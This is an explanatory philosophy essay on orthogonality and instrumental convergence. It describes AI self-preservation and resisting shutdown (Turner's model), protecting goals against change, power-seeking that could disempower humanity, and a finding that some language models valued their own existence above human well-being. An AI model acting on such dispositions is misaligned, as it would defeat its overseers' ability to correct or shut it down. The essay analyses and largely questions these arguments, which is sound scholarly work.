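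The realist may have a better case about particular machines. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn from huge amounts of human writing, including writing about right and wrong. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, one such model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, on the grounds that the goal was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

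This is some evidence that a system can interpret a crude instruction sensibly. But an answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what the system would do if it could act. The answer also reflects GPT-4o's training data, so it doesn't show that skill at planning would by itself have produced the same concern for human life.

### Do beliefs and values come apart?

Another objection is that the orthogonality thesis divides agents too neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and goals, which stay the same. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposes instead the *obliqueness thesis*, that an agent's goals partly depend on its intelligence. On her view, some of an agent's values depend on how it understands the world, so they change as its understanding improves.

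Suppose a woman's main aim is to please the gods of the river, and she learns that they don't exist. She can't keep the same aim and pursue it with better information. She has to decide whether she also cared about the river itself or the customs of her village. Kolnai and Wiggins made a similar point about vague ends.

If Taylor is right, a simple goal is less likely to survive every improvement in an agent's understanding. But we can't infer from this which goal would replace it. The woman might devote herself to protecting the river, or she might stop caring about it.

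Some writers, following the philosopher Nick Land, go further and argue that competition pushes agents toward valuing intelligence for its own sake. An agent that aims to make paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. A rival that values intelligence itself avoids this work, so it should tend to win. Critics usually reply that the paperclip maker can seek intelligence as a means and compete almost as well. It might also gain power early and prevent any rivals from arising.

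It is hard to know how much the extra effort would matter, and it may be very little. The argument concerns which agents would survive, so it is compatible with Armstrong's claim about which agents are possible. The argument's defenders don't expect the survivors to be kind. It also wouldn't show that reason requires anyone to value intelligence for its own sake, because the fact that an agent survives doesn't show that others ought to share its values.

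### What almost any agent would find useful

Skill may tell us more about an agent's subordinate ends, the ones it has only as means. The van needs fuel whether we send it to the hospital or the quarry. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* says that certain things, including resources and the agent's own survival, would help agents achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine that counts sand, for example, must survive to keep counting, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

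Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To show that such agents threaten humanity, we would also need to show that they would seek enough power to permanently disempower everyone. He argues that none of the leading arguments shows this.

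One of those arguments uses a mathematical model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who tried to show that most goals favour keeping one's options open. As a much simpler example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose between two further outcomes. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties, and shutting down comes first in only two of them, so the agent does best by staying on in the other four. If it could choose among nine further outcomes, it would do best by staying on in nine-tenths of the rankings.

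But these fractions are probabilities only if every ranking is equally likely, and engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random. They may try to build a machine that prefers to shut down when they ask it to. The example also doesn't show how far an agent would go to stay on.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Schroeder's theory of reasons had the same problem. If even the slightest increase in the chance of success counts as promoting a goal, then gathering resources promotes nearly every goal, but an agent may have hardly any reason to gather them. If only a large increase counts, gathering resources promotes fewer goals.

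### Giving up a goal

Bostrom also thinks intelligent agents will tend to protect their final goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this.

Suppose Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today, but she doesn't press it. Today she has the goal and is painting the wall. Tomorrow she won't paint, but she will no longer have the goal, so she won't be neglecting the means to any goal she has. If so, she is not instrumentally irrational at any time.

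In an online discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He denies only that giving up the goal is irrational. This fits the wide-scope principle, since dropping an end doesn't violate it.

A critic in the same discussion answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has her goal then, and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it. The paper replies that she can't fail to achieve the goal while she still has it, because any failure comes later, when she no longer has it. The critic responds that instrumental irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not one has failed yet.

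The critic seems to be right about Marian. Today she intends to paint the whole wall, believes she will do so only if she now intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. This is ordinary means-end incoherence. But she could escape it by dropping her goal now instead of letting it lapse tonight. Instrumental rationality therefore requires her either to press the button or to give up the goal, but it doesn't determine which.

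It may also be a mistake to look for a single moment at which Marian is irrational. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A student who puts off her thesis one day at a time might be an example, since one day's delay makes little difference but a year's delay does. Hedden's time-slice view would not allow this kind of irrationality.

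Even if rational agents may abandon their goals, we might still be able to predict that some won't. Imagine a machine that makes ten paperclips a day. If it switched tonight to the goal of making cakes, it would make ten cakes tomorrow. Whether it has anything to lose by switching depends on how it scores the two days.

| What the machine counts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches |
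|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Whatever its goal is on each day | 20 | 20 |

A machine that scores every day by paperclips alone will keep that goal, but one that scores each day by the goal it has that day has no reason to keep its goal, and might even switch to whatever goal is easiest to achieve. Several of Southan's critics say that having a goal, as AI researchers use the word, means judging the future by one's present goal. He grants that people may well build machines that do this. But then we expect the machine to protect its goal because of how people built it, not because instrumental rationality requires it to.

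### Coherent preferences in language models

Existing language models provide some evidence about skill and ends. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly gave each model two descriptions and told it to choose the one it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that fit the choices, allowing for some randomness when two outcomes were close in value.

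The larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and were more transitive. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models' choices did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' preferences were more complete, but noted that decisiveness alone doesn't make preferences coherent.

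Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have values in a meaningful sense, but a sceptic can accept their results and still doubt this. The models had to choose, so a choice doesn't prove that a model had any preference beforehand, just as the student who can't rank law and music must eventually pick one. Combining the answers from both orders of the options also hides some inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. And the experiment relied mainly on what the models stated, not on what they did when they could act.

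*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) accepts the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences and uses the same approach to study models' preferences about education.

Coherence doesn't determine what an agent prefers. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models' choices placed more value on the models' own existence than on human well-being. They also changed one model's utilities to match the views of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios that weren't part of its training. We can't use a test for cycles to decide which of these sets of preferences is better, because a model that reversed all its choices would have exactly as many cycles as before.
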